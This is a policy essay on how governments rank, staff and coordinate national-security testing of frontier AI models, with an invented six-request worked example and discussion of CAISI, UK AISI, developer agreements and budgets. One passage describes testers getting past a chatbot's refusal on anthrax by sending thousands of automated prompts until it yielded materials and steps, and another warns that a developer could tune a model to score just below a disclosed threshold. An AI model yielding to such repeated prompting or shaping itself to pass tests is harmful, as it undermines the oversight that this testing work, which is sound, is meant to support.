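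Intelligence work is also easier to divide than AI testing. An agency can watch a country a little less closely this month and still learn something, but a half-finished AI test is often much less useful because too few runs can't rule out a dangerous success rate. The central body therefore has to choose tests that can be completed in the time available, which is slightly different from ranking requests.

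### An invented example with six requests

Suppose a testing centre has 120 person-days to test a new model, or about six people working through a 30-day access period. Six departments each send in a request on the one-page template. The *value* of each request is the chance that the answer will change a decision, multiplied by the stakes of that decision on a common scale. All the figures are invented.

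| Request | Person-days | Value | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | 50 | 4.5 | 0.090 |
| Bank attacks | 40 | 1.8 | 0.045 |
| Biology | 45 | 3.0 | 0.067 |
| Nuclear | 20 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Fraud | 25 | 1.2 | 0.048 |
| Behaviour outside human control | 30 | 2.4 | 0.080 |

The six tests need 210 days, so the centre can't do them all. Six requests give only 64 combinations, so the centre can check every one. The best combination that fits is worth 8.7, and two different sets reach that total. Choosing tests in order of value per day, and skipping any that no longer fit, is quicker but gives a total of only 8.1. It selects cyber intrusion, human control and fraud, and leaves 15 days unused.

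The centre should first look for requests it can merge. The cyber intrusion and bank attack tests both need a simulated network and software that lets the model act on it. If the testers build these once, the two tests take 65 days instead of 90 and keep their combined value of 6.3. The centre then has time for a set of tests with a total value of 9.9.

| Plan | Tests | Days | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
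| Separate requests, first option | Cyber intrusion, bank attacks, human control | 120 | 8.7 |
| Separate requests, second option | Cyber intrusion, biology, fraud | 120 | 8.7 |
| Cyber requests merged | Combined cyber, fraud, human control | 120 | 9.9 |
| Cyber requests merged, biology required | Combined cyber, biology | 110 | 9.3 |

The order of these steps matters because if the centre ranks before merging and happens to pick the second option, it rejects the bank request and has nothing left to merge. It then stays at 8.7 without realising that merging would have given a better result.

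Merging requests loses value when the combined test answers one of the questions badly. The finance ministry wants the test run on a defended network, while the cyber agency may care more about unknown software flaws. In this example, merging is still worthwhile if it reduces the combined value by less than 1.2. The centre should also keep two requests separate when the government wants them as independent checks on each other.

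### Protecting tests for rare catastrophes

The plan worth 9.9 leaves out biology, which had the second-highest value of the original six. Suppose the health ministry reached its score of 3.0 by estimating a 3% chance that the answer would change a decision, with stakes of 100. At 4%, biology would score 4.0, and the plan that includes it would be worth 10.3, more than the plan that leaves it out. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 3% chance from a 4% chance for a danger that has never occurred, so these scores are too uncertain to be the basis for deciding whether anyone checks the model for help with pathogens.

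A wrong choice would also do far more harm in biology than in fraud, because an epidemic may leave no chance to correct the mistake. Requiring the biology test lowers the total by about 6%, to 9.3. That loss is reasonable to accept in order to avoid relying on the estimate.

But under this rule the biology test displaces the test of behaviour outside human control, which might also reveal a catastrophic danger. Requiring both tests in full would leave 45 person-days, five too few for the cyber intrusion test, and the best plan would be worth only 7.2. If another agency lent the centre five person-days, it could run the cyber intrusion, biology and human control tests, a plan worth 9.9, although the banks would get nothing. The central body should therefore find out how many more person-days it needs, and ask the departments for help, before it drops a test that might reveal a catastrophic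 danger.

The protected minimum can also be smaller than a full test. UK AISI once used automated tests that took a few days to decide which models to examine more closely. A similar check on human control might fit into the ten days that the combined cyber and biology plan leaves free. A short check would miss more than a full test but give the centre some chance of noticing that it had ranked the subject too low.

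Every department will want its subject on the protected list, so the president or prime minister should keep the list short and approve it in advance, much as the American president helps choose the top tier of intelligence priorities.

### Urgent requests and a reserve

Urgent work is certain to arrive, even though nobody knows what it will be. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) records how the war in Ukraine affected British agencies in 2022–23. GCHQ had to reduce other intelligence work to put more people on Russia. At one point, most of the staff in the National Security Secretariat's International Affairs Unit were working on the war. The Joint Intelligence Organisation moved two people away from improving professional standards and methods, work that departments seldom notice the loss of until later. The crisis in Sudan in April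 2023 disrupted SIS less. The relevant teams worked side by side for three days while the rest of the service carried on as normal.

A reserve suits something like the Sudan crisis, but it would have run out early in the Ukraine war, when the agencies needed new priorities.

In the invented example, keeping ten days in reserve leaves 110 for planned work, and the best plan for 110 days is the combined cyber test plus biology. The centre gets both the reserve and the biology test for the same loss of 0.6. This is luck, but setting time aside can lose less value than the number of days suggests, because whole tests rarely fill the available time exactly.

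The reserve's benefit depends on how often urgent requests come. Without a reserve, the centre's planned work is worth 9.9 in a quiet month. If an urgent ten-day request arrives, the centre must drop the fraud test, and the planned work falls to 8.7. With a reserve, the planned work is worth 9.3 either way. The two approaches have the same expected value when the chance of an urgent request is 50%. If the fraud test is already finished when the request comes, the centre must drop the human control test instead, and keeping a reserve is better at any chance above 25%. A centre that logs urgent requests can replace these guesses with its own figures after evaluating a few models.

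Departments will call everything urgent unless the label has conditions. Five rules would cover most cases:

1. A request is urgent only if someone must act before the next regular ranking and the result can reach them in time.
2. The department uses the usual one-page form, and one named official accepts or refuses it within a working day.
3. Testers use the reserve first. When it is empty, the same official chooses which planned test will give way and tells the department that asked for it.
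4. A need that will outlast the current model joins the next regular round, as in the British system.
5. If nobody has claimed the reserve when a third of the access period remains, testers spend it on following up surprising results.

The third rule will probably cause the most argument, but it is the most worth keeping, because an official who has to tell the health ministry that its test has been cancelled will think harder about whether the new request deserves the time.

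### How departments inflate their scores

A department that wants its test done has a strong incentive to exaggerate the test's value. In the example, the two best plans for separate requests are tied at 8.7. If the interior ministry raised its fraud score from 1.2 to 1.3, the plan that includes fraud would win, and the bank and human control tests would be dropped. The ministry need not be dishonest, since nobody could prove that 1.3 was wrong. But once the other departments notice, they will raise their scores too, until every request is rated a top priority and the scores no longer help rank them.

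Departments can also use less obvious methods. A department can describe a 45-day test as a 30-day one, and by the time the testers discover the true length, they will be reluctant to stop. It can also add a popular subject to an unpopular request, for example by changing a modest question about fraud to one about fraud by hostile states.

The best protection is to stop any one department from supplying all the numbers. The evaluator should estimate how many days the work would take. The department making the request should describe the decision it faces and what it would do after each possible result. A specialist outside that department should then judge the stakes on a scale shared by all departments, as the topic experts do for American intelligence. Those experts can come from the intelligence agencies, so a central body copying this approach would need to ensure that nobody judged their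 own employer's request.

The central body could also give each department a fixed number of points to spread over its requests for the year. The interior ministry could still put extra points on fraud, but it would have fewer left for extortion. Equal allowances would be unfair to a cyber agency with many serious questions. If the allowances were unequal, ministers would argue over their size, but they would do so once a year instead of every time a model arrived.

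Finally, the central body can check the departments' predictions. After each decision date, it should judge whether the answer changed what the official did, using the threshold the department wrote down before the test. Suppose a ministry claims that each of five unrelated requests has a 40% chance of changing a decision, and none of them does. If the ministry's estimates were right, this would happen only about 8% of the time, so the central body would have good reason to discount its next estimate.

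This check works poorly for rare dangers. If the health ministry correctly gives each test a 3% chance of changing anything, there is still about a 54% chance that 20 tests in a row will change nothing. The central body can't tell from such a record whether the ministry was honest or exaggerating, so it should not count the record against the ministry when reviewing which subjects to protect.

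## One channel between government and developers

Evaluators can't run a ranked list of tests until a developer gives them access to the model. By May 2026 five large American developers had testing agreements with the government. If seven departments each negotiated with all five, they would need 35 sets of terms covering access, secrecy and publication. If one office acts for all the departments, it needs five agreements with companies and seven understandings with departments. Government requests reach developers only through this office, which is called the *single point of contact*.

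A single channel also reduces the number of people who handle an unreleased model, and so the number who could leak it. But when the office is slow or short of staff, every department has to wait.

### From the approved list to the answer

The office combines the requests for access from all the requirements that the central body has approved. It can ask the developer once for both versions of the model that the finance ministry needs, and the interior ministry can also use the version with safeguards. The office shouldn't change either ministry's question to make the request easier to grant. If the developer won't supply a version, each ministry that needs it should decide whether a weaker answer is still worth having.

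Next, the office negotiates terms, some of which could ruin a test. For example, the developer may want to swap in an improved model partway through. If the finance ministry has already used 12 of its 30 runs, only 18 are left for the version the public will get. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 18 runs about 15% of the time, but would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time. The agreement should therefore either rule out a change of version or provide more time if there is one.

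The office also has to decide what to tell the developer about the test. Engineers need to know the dates, the computing power and the tools the model will use. They don't need to know the threshold, and telling them would let the company adjust the model to score just below it.

The testers then need safe access to the model. If it stays on the developer's computers, its files are less exposed to theft, but the developer may be able to read the government's questions. Moving the files to a government computer keeps the questions private, but officials must then guard one of the company's most valuable secrets. The finance ministry's test could probably run on the developer's computers, but a nuclear test with secret questions probably could not.

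When the test is finished, the office sends the findings to the developer and to recipients inside government. The developer should be able to correct factual errors, such as a wrong version number, but not change the conclusions. Each recipient needs something different, as the bank example shows.

| Recipient | What it receives | What the office holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Records of successful attacks and of ways round its safeguards | Intelligence about real attackers; results for other companies' models |
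| Head of financial stability | The full answer, with its conditions and doubts | Company secrets that don't affect the answer |
| Interior ministry | Findings on the safeguards | Details of payment systems |
| Banks' security staff | What to repair, and by when | Working instructions for an attack |
| Other departments | A catalogue entry with the subject, date and test conditions | The findings, until a department shows why it needs them |

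A result also has to meet the legal conditions under which the recipient can act. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes that developers let CAISI test models two or three weeks before general release, and that CISA receive serious cyber findings directly from CAISI. CISA's director could then use the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public bodies and companies protect themselves, but only after finding that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think that the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably count as significant. Showing that the incident is specific may be harder, because a new model makes many attacks more likely rather than one in particular. CISA should therefore include this legal test in its requirement, so that the evaluator knows to collect evidence on it.

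### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind. The institute would also do research with the companies and, working closely with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so the institute depended on the companies' goodwill.

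On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which later disappeared from the agency's website. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson confirmed the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

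| | Announcement of August 2024 | Announcement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, plus the two renegotiated agreements |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before release, and further assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | No mention of removing them | Developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards |
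| Secret testing | No mention | The agreements support it |
| Other agencies | UK AISI helps with feedback to developers | Evaluators from across the US government may take part |
| Main purpose | Research on safety risks and ways to reduce them | National security, voluntary product improvements and knowledge of international competition |

The 2026 terms suit requesting departments better, because a biosecurity official can help test a model that has no safeguards instead of waiting for a general safety report. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations covers work up to the day of the announcement, so it doesn't show what the new agreements have added.

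Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, although they did not include Meta, which also builds large models. It also reported that Anthropic and CAISI had renegotiated their testing agreement despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. If the Pentagon had been the government's only contact with Anthropic, the dispute might have ended the testing too.

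CAISI is officially industry's "primary" point of contact, which does not rule out others. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that by early August the administration had completed the voluntary cyber-testing framework required by Executive Order 14409. A developer whose model is good at both hacking and biology may therefore have to deal with two groups of officials. In May, Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear how CAISI's agreements would work alongside a federal review then under consideration. The finished framework is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how it fits with those agreements.

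### Why a result may not reach another department

Suppose CAISI finishes the bank test, and the health ministry wants to know whether the same model could break into a company that makes DNA to order. The bank report might contain much of the answer, but the ministry may never see it.

The agreement with the developer could be the first obstacle to sharing results within government. A company may give evaluators access to a model on the understanding that only certain officials will see the results, or that they will use them for only one purpose. NIST's announcement mentions information-sharing and allows evaluators from across government to take part, but it doesn't specify who may read a finished report. Under a narrow agreement, a health official who helped with the test would know the result, but a colleague who needed it a month later would have to ask for the developer's consent.

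Classification can also stop the report from reaching the health official, who may need a security clearance, an approved reason to read it and a secure computer to read it on. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, argues that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form. Khan thinks distributing secret information may be far harder than gathering it. CAISI's own staff also need clearances to receive what other agencies know about weapons and attackers.

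Trade secrets make officials cautious even when nothing is classified. A test report might reveal an unreleased product's weaknesses, launch date or internal design, and a federal employee who discloses such secrets without authority can face prosecution. Companies have reason to claim more protection than they need. The draft Great American AI Act would let developers redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Khan criticises similar wording in OpenAI's proposal as broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan proposes that the developer file a complete copy with a regulator and that someone else settle disputes over redactions.

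Finally, developers may fear that officials will use test data against them. In 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to collaborate regularly with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. CAISI's tests seem to have played little part in the controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but a developer's lawyers could still reasonably ask whether BIS will read CAISI's next report.

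In Congress, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would ease this fear by barring the use of a developer's information to regulate its related activity. The draft Great American AI Act might increase it, because state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports, and violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. A complete bar might prevent officials from using the best evidence of an imminent danger, but giving prosecutors free access would make every voluntary test a legal risk. A better rule would let officials act on a test result to prevent imminent serious harm, but require them to gather separate evidence before imposing a penalty.

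Five further rules would help results travel:

1. Each agreement with a developer allows any department with an approved requirement to receive relevant results, unless the agreement names an exception.
2. The office lists every test in a catalogue that all departments can search, with code names for unreleased models.
3. The evaluator delivers a short unclassified version on the same day as a secret report, or explains in writing why it can't.
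4. The developer marks its trade secrets, and an official outside the testing team settles disputes within two days.
5. Before reusing a result, a department asks the evaluator whether the model version and test conditions fit its own question.

With the catalogue, the health ministry would at least know that a relevant test existed. But someone could guess at a product launch from even a listed test's code name and date, so the office should record who searches the catalogue.

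### Testing once and reusing the result

American agencies already reuse security checks on cloud services, the software and computing power they rent over the internet. Before the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, began in 2011, two agencies that wanted the same email service each examined its security from scratch. Under FedRAMP, an accredited assessor tests the service once against a standard list of security measures, and other agencies can use the evidence. Each agency still decides for itself whether to accept the remaining risk.

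The scheme has made reuse common. GAO found that 24 large agencies increased their authorisations through FedRAMP from 390 to 926 between mid-2017 and mid-2019. However, 15 of the 24 told GAO they did not always use it.

FedRAMP's central review could take a year or more, so in 2016 officials redesigned it, aiming to finish in under six months. Agencies also repeated one another's work, so Congress added a *presumption of adequacy* in 2022, under which an agency should normally treat an existing FedRAMP assessment as good enough for its own decision. In 2025 the programme began replacing much of its paperwork with automated checks.

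Governments could apply the presumption of adequacy to AI testing, but such delays would be too long. Downloadable models are only four to six months behind the best ones, so criminals might have an equivalent model before a year-long review ended. AI results are also harder to reuse, because an AI evaluator answers a particular question about one version of a model under particular conditions, while a cloud assessor checks much the same list for every agency.

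Even so, a department should read any relevant report before it asks for a new test. Suppose a test costs $300,000, and checking an existing report with the evaluator costs $15,000. If the report doesn't meet the department's need, the department pays both sums. Checking first saves money on average if there is more than a 5% chance that the report will meet the need. The department should check while the central body is ranking requests, before the 30 days of access begin.

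Khan questions whether AI testing needs outside assessors like FedRAMP's. FedRAMP uses them because there are too many cloud services for officials to examine themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might start sooner and be more independent than assessors paid by the developer. Khan accepts that a mix of the two may make sense if the number of models grows. CAISI's staff shortage is another reason to use outside assessors for routine checks, which would free its own specialists for questions that need secret information.

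### Why developers want one channel

A developer that deals with one office has fewer contracts to negotiate and fewer officials to trust with an unreleased product. It can also learn things it could not find out alone. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Ball and Frazier add that a short voluntary test is better for a company than a compulsory review or headlines blaming its model for an attack the government never had a chance to prevent.

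OpenAI has supported the idea in the most detail. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the government's main institution for testing frontier models, with a permanent legal basis and a director who reports to a cabinet-level official. Other agencies would lend it staff and share data with it, including information on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasted this preference for civilian testers with the NSA's role in the executive order that President Trump signed the same day.

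The proposal would also bar federal agencies from buying or using a frontier system without a recognised safety evaluation, a requirement close to FedRAMP. Evaluators would test the system as sold, with its safeguards on, so the finance ministry's tests without safeguards would be of little use for this purpose.

OpenAI wants CAISI to test the most capable models before public release, once the centre has enough expertise and capacity. Under its proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. Khan objects that such a requirement would be close to advisory and would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests that a late test could instead trigger a short extension, which would give the centre more time without letting it delay a product indefinitely.

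Developers can favour a central testing body while disagreeing about how much power it should have. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed a system eight days later that resembles aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail testing. OpenAI's proposal would also override state laws on the same risks, so its support for CAISI is partly support for replacing several sets of rules with one.

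### From point of contact to advocate

The main objection to this arrangement is that an office in weekly contact with industry may begin to represent industry's interests. The instructions that made CAISI industry's point of contact also gave it the duty of representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. NIST kept that duty when it last renamed the centre. An evaluator could discover a danger in an American model while colleagues were arguing abroad that its developer needs less regulation.

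In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argues that the contact role departs from the original institute's aim of working with universities and civil society as well as companies. Oduro, a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, acknowledges that this balance was difficult even before 2025 and that the government often handled bias and discrimination inadequately. A department interested in those harms might find that neither the companies nor their government contact wants to test for them.

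Developers can influence CAISI without any improper favour. CAISI needs their models, technical help and former employees. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can slow a test it dislikes, and staff may learn not to ask for it. The fees CAISI could charge large developers under the draft Great American AI Act would bring in money but might make the centre reluctant to offend them.

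Developers could also influence the test methods. Khan warns that if CAISI develops its benchmarks with companies and relies on their measurements, the companies will help define what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral. For example, a developer might persuade the centre that a realistic attack costs no more than $50. The finance ministry's $1,000 limit would then look excessive, and tests run with a lower limit could miss a dangerous ability.

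Parts of this objection have good answers. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, so an office that kept its distance would design worse tests, and a hostile one might get no models to test. Arguing against foreign regulation is also different from hiding a test result from an American health ministry.

The events of 2026 so far are clearer evidence of political control than of industry control. The White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after four days, although he had given up shares in Anthropic to take the job. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that officials were concerned about his ties to the company. However, the critics in the Associated Press report who fear muted findings think the motive would be to please the technology industry, so the two kinds of influence could work together. The halt to public reports makes it harder for outsiders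 to judge either kind.

Separating the centre's jobs would be the most useful safeguard. The staff who negotiate with developers should not write the findings, and another part of the Commerce Department should take over the campaign against foreign regulation. If Congress allows fees, it should set the amounts by law so that a company can't reward a favourable test.

Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decisions about their content itself. Publishing everything would help developers train models to pass, so the centre should keep some test questions secret and let a cleared outside expert inspect them. Khan also calls for *recusal* (staff staying out of cases where they have a conflict of interest) and for waiting periods when people move between companies and government. Clear rules like these might have let Burns run the centre while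 someone else handled Anthropic.

These rules would reduce the time available for testing. If two of the six testers in the earlier example had recently worked for the developer, the centre would lose 40 of its 120 person-days. It could borrow testers from a national laboratory or assign the former employees to another company's model.

Requesting departments also need a safeguard. When the contact office drops or narrows an approved question, it should give the department a written reason and record any refusal by the developer. The department could then appeal to the official who settles disputes over ranking. If the office doesn't respond within a working day and a deadline is close, that official should be able to let the department approach the developer directly, provided it then shares the terms and the result with the office.

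## The expertise needed to write requirements

A department needs somebody who knows what to ask for, even if it goes through the usual channel instead of approaching a developer directly, because the contact office and the evaluator can't fix a question whose purpose they don't understand. The central body also needs experts who can tell whether one test could serve two similar requests and can challenge a department that describes a 45-day test as a 30-day one.

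The need for expertise is most obvious among evaluators. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, testers have to experiment with the software around a model to find out the most it can do, and comb through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see, for example, whether it failed only because a question was faulty. A shortage of testers is easy to notice because tests don't happen. If the department requesting a test lacks expertise, the test still goes ahead but answers the wrong question, which is harder to notice.

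### The intelligent customer

An *intelligent customer* is a buyer who knows enough to specify work and judge the result, even if they couldn't do it themselves. The term is common in British procurement and nuclear safety, where a site operator that hires contractors must still understand their work well enough to take responsibility for it. The finance ministry in the bank example needs someone who would read the evaluator's plan, notice that the simulated bank has no security team, and know whether this matters to the head of financial stability, but it doesn't need anyone who can build a cyber range.

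The official who writes the requirements also has to judge the report. If a model failed a task in all 30 attempts, an intelligent customer would ask how much the evaluator spent on each attempt and whether a gang would have spent more. An official who can't ask such questions must either accept the headline result on trust or ignore it. IFP found that American policymakers seldom get the chance to ask, because the government has too few experts to brief them often, and the briefings they do get tend to be general and sanitised.

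### Knowledge of AI, of the threat and of the decision

Writing a requirement takes knowledge of how AI models behave, how an attack or a weapon works, and what a minister can do about it. Few people know all three. A health ministry would need all of this knowledge if, for example, it wanted to find out whether a new model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, so that it could press the developer for stronger safeguards before release.

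If nobody involved understands AI, the ministry might have the evaluator ask the model 200 questions, once each. If the model refuses to answer any of them, the ministry might wrongly conclude that it is safe. One refusal proves little, because a model may still comply after repeated attempts. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express, describes how testers at UK AISI asked a chatbot for help with making anthrax, and it declined. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

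If nobody drafting the requirements understands pathogens, the ministry might ask only whether the model will produce instructions for making one. If the evaluator answers yes, the ministry still won't know whether the instructions would work or add anything to what a textbook says. A biologist would ask about the steps where novices usually fail, and would request a comparison with people who have only a search engine.

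If nobody knows what the ministry has to decide, the AI specialists and biologists might design an excellent four-month laboratory study of novices. Its results would arrive after the release, when the ministry had lost its best chance to press for changes. The official would need a rougher answer sooner, including which questions got past the safeguards.

A government can hire AI specialists and borrow biologists, but the department that will make a decision usually knows the most about it. If that department leaves the whole requirement to outside experts, it will therefore tend to get a better-designed test that doesn't measure what it needs to know.

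### Budgets and staff

CAISI has little money for helping departments with their questions. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, which is what Congress provided for 2026 and each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer and IFP give about $15 million because they add half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. Both figures are correct for 2026, but the loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 financial years, and the 2026 financial year ended on 30 September.

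The AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year, which is $88 million at the rate The Indian Express uses to convert £360 million to about $480 million. This is almost six times $15 million, which matches Transformer's comparison, and nearly nine times $10 million. The Associated Press says the British budget is about eight times as large, and the difference may be due to rounding or a different year's budget. The £360 million must cover several years, as must the £240 million that Mint's *AI oversight* says the institute received in 2025.

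| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million, or about $88 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff |
| Proposed or promised increase | To $28 million in 2027 | An extra £120 million over an unstated period |

The Indian Express reports that the British institute has roughly 100 employees in total, but the institute counts more than 100 technical staff alone. On either figure, the American centre is probably smaller, with a few dozen people. This fits IFP's estimate that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, since $10 million would then pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power or contractors.

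*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the president's request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million (IFP gives $27 million) in 2027. The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI might gain its own staff but have fewer NIST scientists to borrow.

The request is close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a limited version of CAISI would need to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards. IFP estimates that carrying out all the tasks in the AI Action Plan would cost at least $84 million a year. Even that may be too low for cyber testing. IFP expects many tests to last for years without major updates, which would free engineers for other work, but models solved Zero Energy the first time UK AISI used it.

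Britain may extend its funding lead over the United States. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI. If the money covered three years, the institute would have £106 million a year (about $141 million), five times the American request.

### Cuts at CISA and doubts about the Treasury

CISA should be one of the main users of evaluators' findings, since it works with the hospitals, utilities and local governments that would have to survive an attack, but it has been losing the people who could write its requirements. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reported in June that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since President Trump took office, and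 the White House proposed to cut its budget by a further $700 million. IFP adds that the agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release, which makes it harder for officials to know what to ask about it.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that is often critical of the administration, argues that Executive Order 14409 seems to rely on the Treasury to fill the resulting gap in leadership. The center accepts that the Treasury knows the threats to banks but doubts that it has the expertise to lead a government-wide response.

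Doubt about the Treasury's expertise is reasonable, but more so for some tests than for others. The Treasury can be an intelligent customer for a test of attacks on payment systems. After the release of Mythos, it and the Federal Reserve quickly called bank chiefs to a meeting. It is less well placed to judge whether a test on hospitals should come before one on the power grid. The Treasury also shares its authority with the NSA, which has deep knowledge of hacking. The Brennan Center says the NSA escaped the steepest cuts, despite a purge of its leadership in 2025. But the NSA's knowledge of foreign networks is a poor substitute for CISA's knowledge of what repairs a small water company can make in a week.

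### Changes of director

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. Collin Burns led it for four days in April. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become acting director. Raman was still doing both jobs in November. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

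The centre seems to have continued testing. Transformer's sources said it was still examining frontier models, and its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. The leadership changes are more likely to have damaged informal understandings with departments and developers. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials during the dispute over Mythos, and was gone within weeks. If a department had agreed with Fall by telephone what would count as a dangerous result, it would have had to start again with Raman. A written requirement with a threshold and a named decision owner gives some protection against this. The Associated Press reported departures from the centre, but did not say how many or whether the leadership changes had caused them.

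UK AISI has also had turnover. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, in September 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two new directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It also moved to the Cabinet Office that July. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported a warning from the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

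However, Britain kept access to more of the departing leaders' knowledge. Ilott moved to a senior AI post in the department that then housed the institute. Jade Leung gave up the full-time posts of chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser at the end of September 2026 but became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Departments can still ask either of them why the institute designed a test as it did.

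### Pooling experts or spreading them out

Governments can bring scarce experts together in one place, spread them among departments, or borrow them from elsewhere.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled centre | AI, cyber and biology specialists can build difficult tests together | They may lose touch with the decisions their tests are for |
| Liaison staff in departments | Questions fit the decision, and someone can explain the result | A lone specialist soon falls behind the technology |
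| Secondments | Knowledge moves in both directions at little extra cost | The lending agency is short of a person, and the borrower loses them later |
| National laboratories | Scientists with clearances, secure buildings and knowledge of weapons | They have other missions, so a request may have to wait |
| Federally funded research centres | Long experience of government problems, with few ties to developers | They may share the assumptions of the agency that pays them |
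| Outside contractors | Rare skills at short notice | The government needs an intelligent customer to direct them |

UK AISI mainly brings the expertise together in one organisation. The Indian Express reported that its staff come from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. AISI also keeps in touch with departments through joint work. In February 2025 DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team that would work jointly with the Home Office. It also announced cooperation with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. In a joint team, a Home Office official can object to an unrealistic fraud test while the testers are still designing it.

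CAISI puts AI engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and measurement scientists together in small teams, according to NIST. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported that it also recruits guest researchers and works with non-profit organisations. IFP expects CAISI to rely partly on experts from Homeland Security or the Energy Department for chemical, biological and nuclear tests, so it would need to hire fewer of its own.

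Borrowing people is quick but doesn't replace permanent staff. American agencies can lend staff to CAISI for free, or pay it to carry out evaluations. IFP calls these piecemeal solutions that would not sustain even the limited version of the centre. Spending its own money does give a department a reason to write its requirement carefully, which IFP does not mention. But a rich department could pay to have its request handled before a more important one, so the central body should still approve the work.

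The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Short stays suit people who would never make a career in government, but they require a good handover. A tester who spends five months building a cyber range and leaves a few months later takes much of the knowledge colleagues need to interpret its results. A department that uses contractors also needs its own specialists to judge their work. UK AISI had such specialists when SpecterOps helped it build Zero Energy, but most finance ministries would not have them.

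Pooling experts in one centre gives a government deeper expertise, while spreading them across departments keeps tests tied to real decisions. Suppose a government has $10 million, enough to hire 28 specialists. Split among seven departments, they would form teams of four, large enough to write good requirements but too small to build a difficult test. If all 28 worked in one centre, they could build the test, but each department would depend on people who had never seen how it makes decisions.

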